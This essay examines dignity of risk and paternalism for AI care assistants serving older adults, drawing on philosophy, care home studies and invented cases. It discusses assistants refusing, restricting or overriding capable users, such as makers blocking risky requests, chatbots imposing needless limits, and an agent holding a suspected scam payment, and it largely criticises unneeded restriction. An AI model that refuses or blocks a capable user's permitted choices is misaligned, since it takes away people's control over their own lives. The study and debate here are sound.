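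Providers must take "all reasonable and proportionate steps" to respect the right, but they may balance it against other rights, the safety of staff and residents, and other laws. Nobody can enforce the right in court, although an older person can complain to a commissioner. The Act's principles also make safety, health, wellbeing and quality of life the "primary consideration" in care, without ranking the four. The Act is stricter about restrictive practices, such as physical restraint. Outside emergencies, providers may use them only with informed consent and as a last resort to prevent harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time necessary. The rights apply only to funded care, so none of this covers a chatbot that someone downloads for herself.

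### Neglect, independence and indifference

Neglect means failing to provide needed care that one has a duty to give. Accepting a refusal is not neglect if the offer of care was genuine and remains open. Foundas describes a resident with swallowing difficulties who turns down thickened drinks because a cup of tea is her only pleasure. She might agree to thicken everything else if staff let her have the tea, sat her in the right position and found a suitable cup. Staff who handed her the tea and left would respect her choice but neglect her swallowing difficulties.

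Dignity of risk concerns who decides, whereas independence means managing without help. Langmann (2025) draws this distinction in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology*, a review of 23 publications, and notes that people who need a lot of help can still make their own decisions. For example, a man who cannot stand might decide to go to a football match in the snow, even though he needs an aide to push him there. Conversely, some of the reviewed publications describe relatives pressing older people to accept devices that promise independence, often to ease the relatives' own minds.

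Indifference is harder to detect, because an indifferent carer and a respectful one may both let the person go ahead. A respectful carer first asks why the choice matters, explains the danger and looks for a safer way to get the same thing. An assistant that records "user declined" and never mentions the matter again has done none of this.

### The case against overruling a capable adult

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible and he knows about it, Mill thought others should warn him but not stop him.

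The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only because it may be uninformed, unfree or made without capacity, and can include a short delay to check. Hard paternalism interferes, for the person's own good, with a choice that is informed, free and made with capacity. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. Pulling a man off an unsafe bridge is soft paternalism if he hasn't heard about the danger, and hard paternalism if he has understood the warning and still wants to cross.

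Some care researchers distinguish soft from hard paternalism differently than Feinberg does. *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making* (Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues, 2024) also separates the two by how easily a person can resist the influence, so that nudging is soft and pressure is hard. But a gentle nudge can be aimed at a fully informed choice. Under Feinberg's test, that nudge would be hard paternalism if it counted as interference at all.

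Mill's and Feinberg's reasons for leaving a capable person alone combine into one argument:

1. A capable adult usually knows her own circumstances and values better than the people who want to interfere.
2. Running her own life matters to her even when she runs it badly.
3. The risk falls mainly on her.
4. She understands the danger, has capacity and is choosing freely.
5. Others may therefore inform her, warn her and argue with her, but they may not force or trick her for her own good.

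Mill relied heavily on the claim that people know their own interests best. That claim is partly factual, so technology could weaken it. An assistant that has recorded a year of stumbles may predict Joan's next fall better than she can. But Joan would still know much better how much her bath or her privacy matters to her, and a sensible decision depends on that as well as on the risk of a fall. Feinberg relied more on the value of running one's own life, which he compared to a nation's sovereignty. One country may not take over another just because it would govern it better, so on this view even a perfect predictor would have no right to take over Joan's decisions.

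### Risks to other people

Foundas presents a composite case based on real experience. George, a care home resident in his eighties, insists on swallowing his tablets whole, although a speech pathologist has recommended crushing them to reduce the risk of choking. His doctor finds that he has capacity, and he signs an agreement accepting the risk. Watching him nearly choke distresses his carers, and their employer has a duty to protect their psychological health.

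Foundas concludes that a resident's view should not always prevail when a choice affects others. This is plainly right for another of Foundas's examples, a resident whose mobility scooter endangers other people, but less convincing for distress. If distress alone could justify an override, Alison's worry would give her a veto over much of her mother's life. George's employer could first change who gives him his tablets, train the carers to deal with choking, or ask his doctor whether any of the medicines come in liquid form.

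### Choices that end later freedom

Mill made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A similar argument could apply to Joan. A bad fall might put her in a nursing home for good, so stopping her now might preserve more of her freedom overall.

That argument would justify far too much, because driving, skiing and living alone at 82 can all end in permanent dependence. A slavery contract is meant to take away freedom, whereas a risky choice only might, and making such choices is a large part of being free. Protection can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke*, a relative said that a resident had walked into the home but staff no longer got him to walk, and the relative blamed the wheelchair for his decline. The stroke might also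 explain the decline, but people who rarely walk do tend to lose strength. The chance of a permanent loss is a good reason to check that Joan understands the risk, but not to make the decision for her.

### Choices shaped by loneliness or poor services

A person can have full capacity to choose and still have only bad options. *One Chance to Get it Right*, a study of decisions to discharge hospital patients to care homes, describes a man who agreed to go because he didn't want to "be a trouble" to his family. Another patient's daughter said her mother could go home only with someone there almost all the time, which the services didn't provide. Patients like these were then encouraged to see the decision as their own.

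Poor services can lead people to settle for the safer option, but they can also push people towards danger. A man might refuse help with bathing because the care agency sends a different stranger every week, and a lonely woman might keep climbing a ladder to feed a neighbour's cat because it is her only company. Bad options don't make these choices involuntary. If they did, few poor or isolated people could ever make a decision that others had to respect. Overruling the man would also leave him with the same care agency and less control. It would be better to ask him what would make the help acceptable, and then try to get him a regular carer.

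### Respect as an excuse

Leaving people alone is meant to respect their choices, but sometimes nobody has checked whether they made one. In England, local boards review cases in which an adult has died or suffered serious harm and agencies may have failed to work together. The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covers 652 reviews completed between 2019 and 2023, and 82% of the people involved had died. In a sample of 229 reviews, 58% found shortcomings in how professionals dealt with mental capacity, and 44% found a lack of "professional curiosity". The analysis criticises professionals who assumed that self-neglect was a "lifestyle choice". These reviews select cases that went badly, so they cannot show how often leaving someone alone turns out well.

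According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2*, a parliamentary committee found that health and social services sometimes used the legal presumption of capacity to justify doing nothing, occasionally deliberately. In a 2015 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2015), a speaker described vulnerable adults who stopped using services and came close to harm without anyone checking whether they could make that decision. Self-neglect may also develop through a series of what PolicyBristol, a policy unit at the University of Bristol, calls "non-decisions", as when someone gradually stops washing without ever deciding to.

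Staff can use safety as an excuse in the same way. The relative in the stroke study suspected that wheeling residents around was quicker than helping them walk. *Age-Related Changes to Eating and Swallowing Impact Frailty* warns that where staff are scarce, clinicians may prescribe softer food so that residents can eat unsupervised. The makers of a care assistant AI will be tempted to have it accept a user's first refusal, which saves the cost of following up, and to have it block anything risky, which reduces their exposure to lawsuits.

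### How care staff, families and residents handle risk

Most studies of care homes find that staff lean towards restriction, even when the evidence for it is poor. Okon, Chan and O'Keeffe (2024), in *In Limbo*, surveyed senior nurses from Irish nursing homes, 63 of whom replied. The nurses read about Joe, a 72-year-old who has had a stroke but can express himself clearly. A hospital has put him on thickened drinks, which are meant to keep fluid out of his lungs. On a hot day he says they don't relieve his thirst and demands plain water. Most of the nurses (54%) would not give it to him, 30% would, and the rest gave no clear answer. Some wanted his family's approval first.

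Almost a third of the nurses would thicken a resident's drinks more than a specialist had recommended, but only 6% would ever thicken them less. The survey was small and concerned an imaginary patient, though nearly half of the nurses had met a similar case. Okon and colleagues report no good evidence that modified diets reduce pneumonia in people with swallowing problems, and they link thickened drinks to lower fluid intake. Ward and Bowman (2025), in *Oropharyngeal dysphagia management and informed consent*, also find no convincing evidence of protection. Joe might well be giving up his water for very little benefit.

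Fear of blame affects how much risk care staff let residents take. *Exploring the organisation and delivery of falls management in care homes*, a study in England, found that staff disagreed about how to balance safety and independence, and felt that outside criticism had made homes more averse to risk. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, nursing assistants in Hunan, China, said that when they could keep watch, they let residents walk or wash by themselves. They became more restrictive when they couldn't supervise, partly because an accident could bring complaints and financial penalties.

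Going outside alone raises similar fears. American nursing homes often restrict it for residents with dementia, and nurses worry about malpractice claims and discipline, according to Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues (2026) in *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*. In an earlier study they cite, staff linked such restrictions to depression, anxiety and isolation. The researchers designed a training programme with 53 stakeholders, including staff, regulators, relatives and residents, but have not yet tested whether it improves residents' lives. *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents* reports that an estimated 50,000 of the 80,000 people with dementia in Dutch care facilities live in closed units.

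Staff interviewed for *Finding the way* saw clear benefits in taking residents with dementia for walks but often lacked the time, so closed doors are not the only obstacle to going outside. People with dementia may judge some outdoor risks better than others expect. Participants in *Understandings and Perceived Benefits of Outdoor-Based Support for People Living with Dementia* recognised the dangers of ice and hot weather without prompting from the organisers. But people well enough to join such a study probably judge risks better than many residents of closed units.

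Relatives sometimes think that staff are too permissive. Mortensen and colleagues interviewed 13 relatives of nursing home residents, most with dementia, at three homes in Norway. One daughter wondered why her mother could refuse food in the evening and then have very low blood sugar in the morning. The relatives suspected that many refusals came from illness or a practical obstacle, and wanted staff to find the cause and persuade the resident without force. They were mostly asking for soft paternalism. Nurses recruited the relatives from regular visitors, so the study may have missed families who visit less or who favour more freedom.

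There is much less evidence about what residents want. In *I'm Not a Risk-Taker*, Behrens, Anderson and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven nursing home residents with dementia, who described themselves as avoiding risk. Seven people cannot represent care home residents in general, but dignity of risk doesn't require anyone to take risks, so a resident who wants an escort to the garden should have one.

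Care staff may be willing to change. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) collected more than 600 surveys from health workers in Nova Scotia, Canada, for *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*. Most of the workers knew little or nothing about dignity of risk but thought it important to put into practice. The barriers they named included ageism, fear of liability and a narrow focus on safety. A company that modelled its assistant's settings on current care home practice would copy those barriers too.

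### Earlier and present wishes in dementia

Capacity can decline after someone has left clear instructions. In one hypothetical case, Ruth, a vegetarian for fifty years, told her assistant when she was well never to order meat for her, even if dementia made her ask for it. She now has moderate dementia, is cheerful most days, and asks for bacon every Friday.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give authority to the earlier Ruth. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he separated experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. Enjoying a sandwich is an experiential interest, while living by one's principles is a critical one. Dworkin thought people keep their critical interests after they lose the ability to think about their lives as a whole. On his view, respecting Ruth's autonomy would mean following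 the instruction she gave while she still had that ability.

Dworkin's own, much harder example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argued that treating her would violate her autonomy, even though she was enjoying her life.

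The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that decisions should serve the patient as she is now. She pointed out that many people do not live by an overall plan, and that those who write instructions may know little about what dementia will be like. A healthy person can also change her mind as she learns more, but her written instructions stay as they were when she signed them. Dresser would therefore treat Margo if the treatment would let her go on enjoying life without great suffering.

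Dworkin's view implies that the assistant should not order Ruth's bacon, while Dresser's implies that it should, as long as the bacon does her no serious harm. Neither view makes her latest request decisive. If Ruth had diabetes and kept asking for cake that she had once ruled out, Dresser would have to consider how ill it would make her, and Dworkin would have to consider why she had ruled it out. He would give less authority to an instruction meant only to spare her from feeling ill than to one that expressed her deepest values.

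The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska offered a middle position in 1999. She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, in the sense of caring about them and thinking them worth caring about, even when they can no longer plan a life around them. So before choosing between the two Ruths, someone could remind her that she doesn't eat meat. If she is horrified, she had probably forgotten, and the conflict disappears. If she laughs and says she likes bacon now, the conflict remains.

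Nursing home staff in *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* combined what families knew of a resident's past with what they saw themselves every day. They also found that constant questions about preferences could tire residents, so an assistant should not question Ruth at length every Friday. Dresser has the better case on everyday pleasures, because refusing the bacon would upset Ruth every week for a reason she may no longer grasp. Dworkin's view is stronger when following the old instruction places little burden on the person now. If Ruth had asked that her former colleagues never hear recordings of her confused conversations, she would lose almost nothing now if everyone honored that request.

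### Desmond and the stairs

Desmond Hale, another invented user, is 84 and has fallen on his stairs three times since the spring. The last fall cracked a bone in his wrist. His bed, his only bath and the window where he watches the harbour are all upstairs. His son wants to put a bed in the dining room, but Desmond refuses to stop using the stairs. His assistant controls the lights, orders supplies and makes calls.

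Human carers find such cases hard. *Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia* describes a homecare worker who felt unsteady on a client's steep stairs and worried whenever the client was slow to answer the door. Another carer in the study was trying to prevent falls and thought the woman she looked after saw her as "a jailer".

The assistant should first find out whether Desmond understands the danger. He can describe all three falls, expects that he may fall again, and says he would rather take the chance than sleep where he eats. Nothing in that answer suggests he lacks capacity.

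He also needs a proper warning. Three falls in a few months make another likely, and a broken hip could force him to give up the house as well as the stairs. This argument is fair because it is true and appeals to something he cares about. The assistant shouldn't exaggerate the odds or repeat the warning every time he goes up to bed. It could reasonably raise the subject again after another fall or when his health changes.

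Much of the risk may be avoidable without stopping him. A new medicine could be making him dizzy, or his glasses could be out of date. The assistant can offer to book a medication review and an eye test, and to find someone to fit a second handrail or price a stairlift. It can suggest a shoulder bag so he has both hands free. Perske saw the same approach in Örebro, where deaf men worked at heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for it.

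Refusing to turn on the landing light would be a bad way to discourage Desmond from climbing the stairs, since he would probably climb them in the dark. Falsely telling him that the upstairs heating had failed would be trickery and hard paternalism.

Some new facts would change the answer. If Desmond started carrying his baby granddaughter upstairs, the risk would no longer be mainly his, and his son could rightly insist that he stop carrying her. If he suddenly became confused, he would need medical attention before anyone relied on what he said about the stairs. If he turned out to be climbing them mainly because the downstairs toilet was broken, the assistant should offer to call a plumber. A fourth fall would justify another conversation and another look for causes, but not stopping him if he still understood the danger and wanted to sleep upstairs, even though the next fall might kill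 him.

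## Overriding an instruction: refusing, delaying and acting anyway

Desmond can climb his stairs without his assistant's help, but he needs its cooperation for other choices, such as ordering whisky, moving his savings or switching off the fall detector. If it doesn't carry out an instruction, its response could range from a short pause to calling an ambulance he has refused. A reason that justifies pausing may not be enough to justify calling the ambulance.

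### Why each response needs its own reason

Declining to help is usually the mildest override, because the user can often get the task done another way. A human helper may decline because a task offends her conscience or because she is tired. Neither reason applies to an AI assistant, so its maker needs a reason for having it decline that concerns the user or other people. That reason has to be stronger when the user can't manage the task without the assistant.

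Persuading a user is not overriding her as long as she can still say no and get what she asked for. But software can repeat a request all day, so its maker has to limit how many times it asks.

Delay makes sense only if something useful can happen in the meantime. A few hours might let a frightened man calm down or a bank check an account number. If waiting would achieve nothing, the assistant is in effect refusing the instruction. A delay also needs a fixed end, because the user can lose a train ticket, a house purchase or a hospital appointment by waiting.

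Restricting a function, for example by blocking gambling sites, refuses a whole class of requests in advance. Whoever sets the restriction, often a relative, cannot know the circumstances of each request, so they need good evidence about the user over time and a date for reviewing the restriction. The user may discover the restriction only when a button doesn't work.

Acting against a refusal needs the strongest justification when it affects the user's body, home or money. Serious harm should be imminent, and there should be enough doubt about whether the refusal is informed and voluntary for the interference to count as soft paternalism. Small, reversible actions need less justification. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) describes a smart home that detects a flood, shuts off the water and asks the householder what to do next. The paper argues that asking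 an outsider instead would undermine her autonomy unless she was incapacitated.

### The Andersons' medication robot

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built one of the first systems for deciding how long to accept a refusal. Their robot reminds a patient to take medicine. If she refuses, it can accept the refusal, remind her again later or notify an overseer such as a doctor. Notifying an overseer is reporting rather than overriding her, but a system could use the same method to choose between obeying and refusing an instruction.

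The robot weighs three duties, which UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, lists as securing the benefits of the medicine, preventing harm from a missed dose and respecting the patient's autonomy. The Andersons treat these as prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The system works in four steps:

1. A doctor enters the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the benefit of taking it and how long that benefit would take to disappear.
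2. The software scores each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The scores for harm and benefit change as the hours pass.
3. It compares the scores using a rule learned from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases.
4. It takes the action that the rule prefers, and compares again as the scores change.

The Andersons found the rule using inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule consistent with a set of examples. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested the technique on a type of medical dilemma with 18 possible combinations of the three duties. Four training cases were enough to produce a rule that covered the rest. Hooker and Kim (2018) report in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that, under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either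 cause any harm or lose a large benefit.

Hooker and Kim then take a patient who refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. They score the robot's two options like this:

| Option | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Neither option causes harm, and the patient loses only a small benefit by going without the medicine. Under the rule, the robot therefore has no reason to challenge her, and it says nothing.

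Suppose she refuses a heart tablet instead. The doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2, which builds evenly over 12 hours. After six hours, keeping quiet scores −1 on preventing harm, which satisfies the rule's condition about harm. If her refusal is not fully autonomous, the robot should now notify the doctor.

The scores are less objective than they look, because somebody decided that a little comfort scores 1 and going against a refusal scores −2, and another patient might reverse those values. Hooker and Kim also argue that fixed scores fail when many people stand to gain. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 others each gained one point, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh them, although the wrong done to her would be the same if only one person gained. This objection is strong against a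 system that adds up benefits across people, but it matters less for a rule that applies separate thresholds to a single patient, as the medication rule does.

The rule was also learned from only four training cases. It gives an answer for all 18 combinations, but these leave out much of what a nurse would ask about, such as whether the tablets make the patient dizzy or whether she has already discussed stopping them with her doctor. For a later program called GenEth, Anderson and Anderson drew rules from a consensus of ethicists and checked them with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists. Such a test measures agreement with ethicists, so it is little help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons argue that machines should not make choices in those cases. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to avoid them. For example, when a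 patient refuses a tablet, a robot has to either send a message or not send one.

The most serious problem is that the robot cannot assess the patient's capacity. The learned rule depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, but the robot has no way to measure this. The Andersons later designed a version for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its inputs include a low battery, a refused dose and an ignored warning, but not whether the patient understands what she is refusing. In one worked example, warning her scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying someone scores −2. Those scores would be the same for a lucid patient and a delirious one unless a person changed them.

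Hooker and Kim go further and deny that notifying the doctor violates the patient's autonomy. On their account, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what she plans to do, and preferring that the doctor not know is not a plan. This seems too narrow. Joan may well plan to tell Alison about her fall herself, after she has seen a doctor, and a message from her assistant would interfere with that plan. Their practical suggestion is better. If the patient would lose some privilege because of the notification, they would require her informed consent in advance, given after a real discussion and with a realistic option to say no.

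### Autonomy above safety

Sorell and Draper developed a different approach for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a mobile robot with an arm, called Care-O-bot, for older people living alone. Sorell and Draper list six values that such a robot should promote:

- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- independence, or acting on those goals without needing other people's permission, help or money
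- enablement, or having the means to carry out one's choices
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm
- privacy, or being able to act unobserved
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to new people

When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety. Sorell and Draper argue from how people treat younger adults. A forgetful or injured person of 45 is allowed to make her own mistakes, and being older does not by itself make anyone worse at deciding. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, the robot should let her turn off its prompts about the walker. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. But they want a high threshold for serious harm, because a low one would leave older people very little to decide.

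Their clearest exception is a user who asks a lifting robot to drop her from a balcony. They argue that the robot should refuse even if she is thinking clearly, because it normally couldn't tell whether she was. But a robot can't tell whether someone asking for a biscuit is thinking clearly either, so the case for refusing must also depend on the fact that a mistake would kill her. They also allow that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes, but they don't specify when. They designed the framework for people with nearly full cognitive abilities, so it offers little guidance on someone like Ruth, the former vegetarian with dementia.

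Draper and Sorell (2016) organised 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK to see whether others shared this ranking (*Ethical values and social care robots for older people*). The 123 participants were older people, paid carers, and people who cared for a relative or friend. They discussed four invented users. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions that she walk to the window. Frank, 89, doesn't want to join an online fishing forum. Nina, 70, has become rude since her stroke, and her robot withholds help until she says please. Louis, 75, falls about once a week, plays poker online and won't let the robot tell his family when he falls.

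Participants generally put autonomy first, except when there was a risk of serious harm. They preferred a compromise to one side getting its way entirely. One carer suggested letting Marie choose when to exercise, so that it wouldn't clash with her favourite television programme. Participants were happier with persuasion by people than by a robot, partly because they doubted that a robot would stop when it should. Some feared that Marie would become dehydrated if her robot refused to fetch drinks in order to make her walk. One participant found it "dreadful" that Nina's robot would withhold help.

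Louis, by contrast, had recently lain on the floor for hours after a fall and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had taken turns looking after him. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if he had told it not to. Most participants would give him time to get up first, and a Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Participants would let him choose whom to call and, within narrow limits, how long to wait, but not switch the alarm off completely. That is more protective than the original framework, in which Sorell and Draper suggested that users might even decide what counts as an emergency.

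Some participants also accepted restrictions that left Louis another way to do what he wanted. They thought his family could take his walking sticks if he still had a frame, or block poker on the robot because he could gamble elsewhere. That reasoning works only if he can actually use the alternative, and a housebound man whose only screen is on his robot cannot easily gamble elsewhere. Others thought Louis should consult a doctor before his family took the sticks, since he might respond by walking with no support.

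Paid carers were the least willing to give way. One would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he accepted the alarm. A care agency may have good reasons for setting such a condition, but the condition puts heavy pressure on anyone whose alternative is a care home.

The focus groups are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is, because the researchers deliberately did not count opinions. Many participants came from the project's existing user panels. The researchers also searched the transcripts for the six values they had already proposed, which made the list easier to confirm than to overturn. In Louis's scenario, they described a bad outcome before asking about the alarm. Participants might have been more relaxed about a man who had always managed to get up.

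Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, drew on the same discussions to argue that limiting older people's autonomy now can protect it later. The argument is most convincing in rehabilitation. A man recovering from a stroke might ask his robot not to fetch things he can reach, because he wants to use his arm again. He has chosen the goal, and he or his physiotherapist can check whether the exercise is working. Marie has not agreed to any such plan, so appealing to her later freedom would justify too many restrictions, as it would with Joan.

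Jenkins and Draper also give some weight to carers' interests. They say a "relatively trivial" interest such as leisure gambling should count for less than a relative's interest in not inheriting debt problems. Louis's daughters-in-law cook, clean and wash for him, so they have a fair claim to be heard about the work his choices create for them. But part of the dispute is whether his poker is trivial. Some participants also suspected that relatives who wanted to stop the gambling were protecting their inheritance.

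### What people will accept from a machine

The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that collects public views on robots, ran an online poll about Emma, a fictional 68-year-old alcoholic who asks her care robot for a drink although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. Respondents were more willing to have the robot obey if Emma owned it. People chose whether to answer, so the poll can't represent the public, but it shows that ownership can affect judgements about a user's rights.

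Who owns the robot is a poor basis for the decision, since it would give a woman who couldn't afford her own robot less say over her life. Emma's dependence on alcohol matters more. It may be a reason to doubt that she is choosing freely, but sudden withdrawal can cause seizures in heavy drinkers, so a robot that stopped serving her without medical advice could do more harm than the drink.

Forcing treatment on someone is much harder to defend than refusing them a drink. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents aged 69 to 97 from nine care homes in southern Finland. The residents heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicated a patient. Most reacted with fear or dislike, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether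 a human nurse would be better. Some thought it worse for a person to do this knowingly, while others said that a human could at least explain the decision or question the doctor.

The researchers then ran four experiments. In the first, 135 visitors to a Finnish library read one of four versions of a story set in 2035. A doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, and the nurse either forces the patient to take it or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale. They preferred nurses who respected the refusal, and they rated a robot that used force about one point lower than a human who did. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated robots and humans about equally.

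The extra disapproval of robots that used force persisted in three further experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 participants. These experiments varied whether the nurse was competent, whether the patient later died and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI. This is good evidence that people object to forced medication by robots in particular. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because participants read that the medicine was not strictly necessary for this patient. Participants might have been more forgiving if the patient had been refusing insulin while severely confused.

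People who live and work in care homes also distinguish persuasion from control. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) studied plans for a nursing home robot that would remind residents about therapy and guide them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first. A relative said it should "motivate but not decide". One therapist said staff usually try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell when a second attempt was worthwhile.

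Residents and caregivers stopped agreeing when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. One resident said that she didn't want to burden the robot. A caregiver replied that some residents couldn't judge the danger and that staff might be unable to find them afterwards, so "safety comes first". That rule may be right for a resident who gets lost but would be a poor one for a resident who knows the way and wants ten minutes alone, so the robot's makers would need to let staff set it for each resident.

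AI products already impose restrictions of this kind on people with cognitive impairment. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied how 45 such people used medical chatbots, health apps, memory training tools and companion software. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on caregivers, half of them doctors, for the other 14. Twenty-two of the 45 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe.

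Almost all the participants with mild impairment found some of the systems' protections restrictive, confusing or tiring, and one called the accessibility features "big barriers". When one man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a scan of a family member's face. Another participant complained that a system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult," he said, "and I should have my own dignity." A third wanted only a general idea about a health question, but the software always told him to ask a doctor.

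Caregivers were more positive, and valued limits on what the systems would say and a clear point at which a person had to take responsibility. Meng and colleagues conclude that restrictions can help people with severe impairment but reduce the autonomy of those with mild impairment. The conclusion about mild impairment has better support because it comes from the users themselves. The evidence about severe impairment comes from caregivers, one of whom said that a patient "just does whatever she's told". She may be silent because the restrictions suit her, or because she can no longer object to them. Meng and colleagues warn against treating a lack of complaints as a sign that a design works.

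A participant with moderate impairment endorsed limited information more directly, saying it would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me". Settings could follow such judgements and change with a person's abilities. If a user still knows what time she wants to take her tablets, it is hard to justify making her have a relative's face recognised before she can move a reminder by half an hour.

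### Holding a payment to stop a scam

Leonard Pike, a fictional 79-year-old widower, gets a call from a man who says he works in the fraud department at Leonard's bank. The man says thieves are emptying Leonard's account, so Leonard must move his $24,000 in savings to a "safe" account within the hour and tell nobody. Leonard has full decision-making capacity. He asks his AI agent, which pays his bills, to send the money.

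Delay is unusually useful here because the scam depends on haste and secrecy, and a bank often can't recover the money once it has gone. Leonard also wants to keep his savings, so stopping him long enough to check the story serves his own purpose. If he wanted to give the same sum to his grandson's struggling bakery, the agent might think it a bad investment, but there would be no deception to uncover.

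US brokerage firms already have a power to delay in such cases. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, introduced it in 2018 as Rule 2165. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes an impairment leaves unable to protect their own interests. If the firm reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited such a customer, or is trying to, it may temporarily hold a withdrawal. An amendment that took effect in 2022 extended the power to trades. As amended, the rule sets these limits:

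| Stage | Longest hold | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 business days | Start a review immediately, and within two business days notify those authorised to use the account and any trusted contact, unless it suspects them or cannot reach them |
| First extension | 10 more business days | Have a review that supports its suspicion |
| Second extension | 30 more business days | Have reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court |

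A hold can therefore last 55 business days, or about eleven weeks, and a regulator, agency or court can end or extend it. The broker who handles the account cannot impose one alone, because the firm must give that authority to people in named supervisory, compliance or legal roles. The rule permits holds but doesn't require them.

A companion rule, Rule 4512, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The customer can decline and still open the account. The firm may ask the contact about possible exploitation, the customer's health and whereabouts, or who holds a power of attorney. The role gives the contact no authority to trade or move money. Ordinary chatbots have begun to offer similar features, such as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact.

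Some evidence suggests that powers like these help. FINRA added the 30-day extension after firms and other groups told it that 25 business days was sometimes too short for an investigation. That suggests firms use the rule in cases that take time to settle, but it doesn't show how often a hold saves money. The economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi studied state laws that gave financial firms similar powers, and found a modest fall in reported cases of suspected elder financial exploitation. Those laws generally combined holds with reporting and legal protection for firms, so any of these could explain the fall. Neither source shows how often firms delay payments that customers had good reasons to make.

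### Should an AI agent be able to hold a payment?

Leonard's agent may be better placed than his bank to spot the scam. The bank might see only a transfer that he has authorised. The agent might have heard him repeat the caller's instructions and could notice that he has never paid this account before. If it sends the money without questioning the request, it helps the thief by taking Leonard's words too literally.

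Still, the agent should not have the brokers' full power. A brokerage has compliance staff who can investigate, and a regulator can punish it for abusing a hold. Leonard's agent may have only a support page. It may also control several of his accounts at once, so a mistaken hold could stop him from paying for anything. And its maker might be tempted to have it block every unusual payment to avoid being sued, which would leave users with late rent and lost deposits.

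A pause of a few hours would be easier to defend. The agent would tell Leonard at once that it has not sent the money and explain that real banks don't ask customers to move savings to a "safe" account. It would ask whether the caller told him to keep the transfer secret. It could offer to ring the bank on the number printed on his card, or to call someone he trusts. It should not pretend that a technical fault stopped the payment, because Leonard might read his account details to the caller to try to fix it.

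That first interruption provides most of the benefit, so the pause could end the next morning unless the bank has found a problem. If the bank needs longer, it should place its own hold under the rules that apply to it. In 2024, for example, UK banks gained the power to delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate. If Leonard agrees, the agent could tell the bank why it was concerned.

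Leonard may refuse to call anyone and insist that the man on the phone is genuine. His insistence doesn't show that he has understood the warning, since scammers often coach their victims to expect one. When the pause ends, the agent could still decline to make the transfer itself and leave him to arrange it through the bank. This would be a refusal rather than a longer hold, because he could still move his money. If he can't use the bank's website or telephone system without the agent, it should connect him to a member of staff, because otherwise its refusal would give it more control over his savings than FINRA gives a broker.

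## Confidentiality, its exceptions and permission given in advance

Joan's assistant has information that Alison would want, but no payment to hold and no dangerous request to refuse. Doctors and social workers often hear secrets like Joan's and have detailed rules on when they may pass them on.

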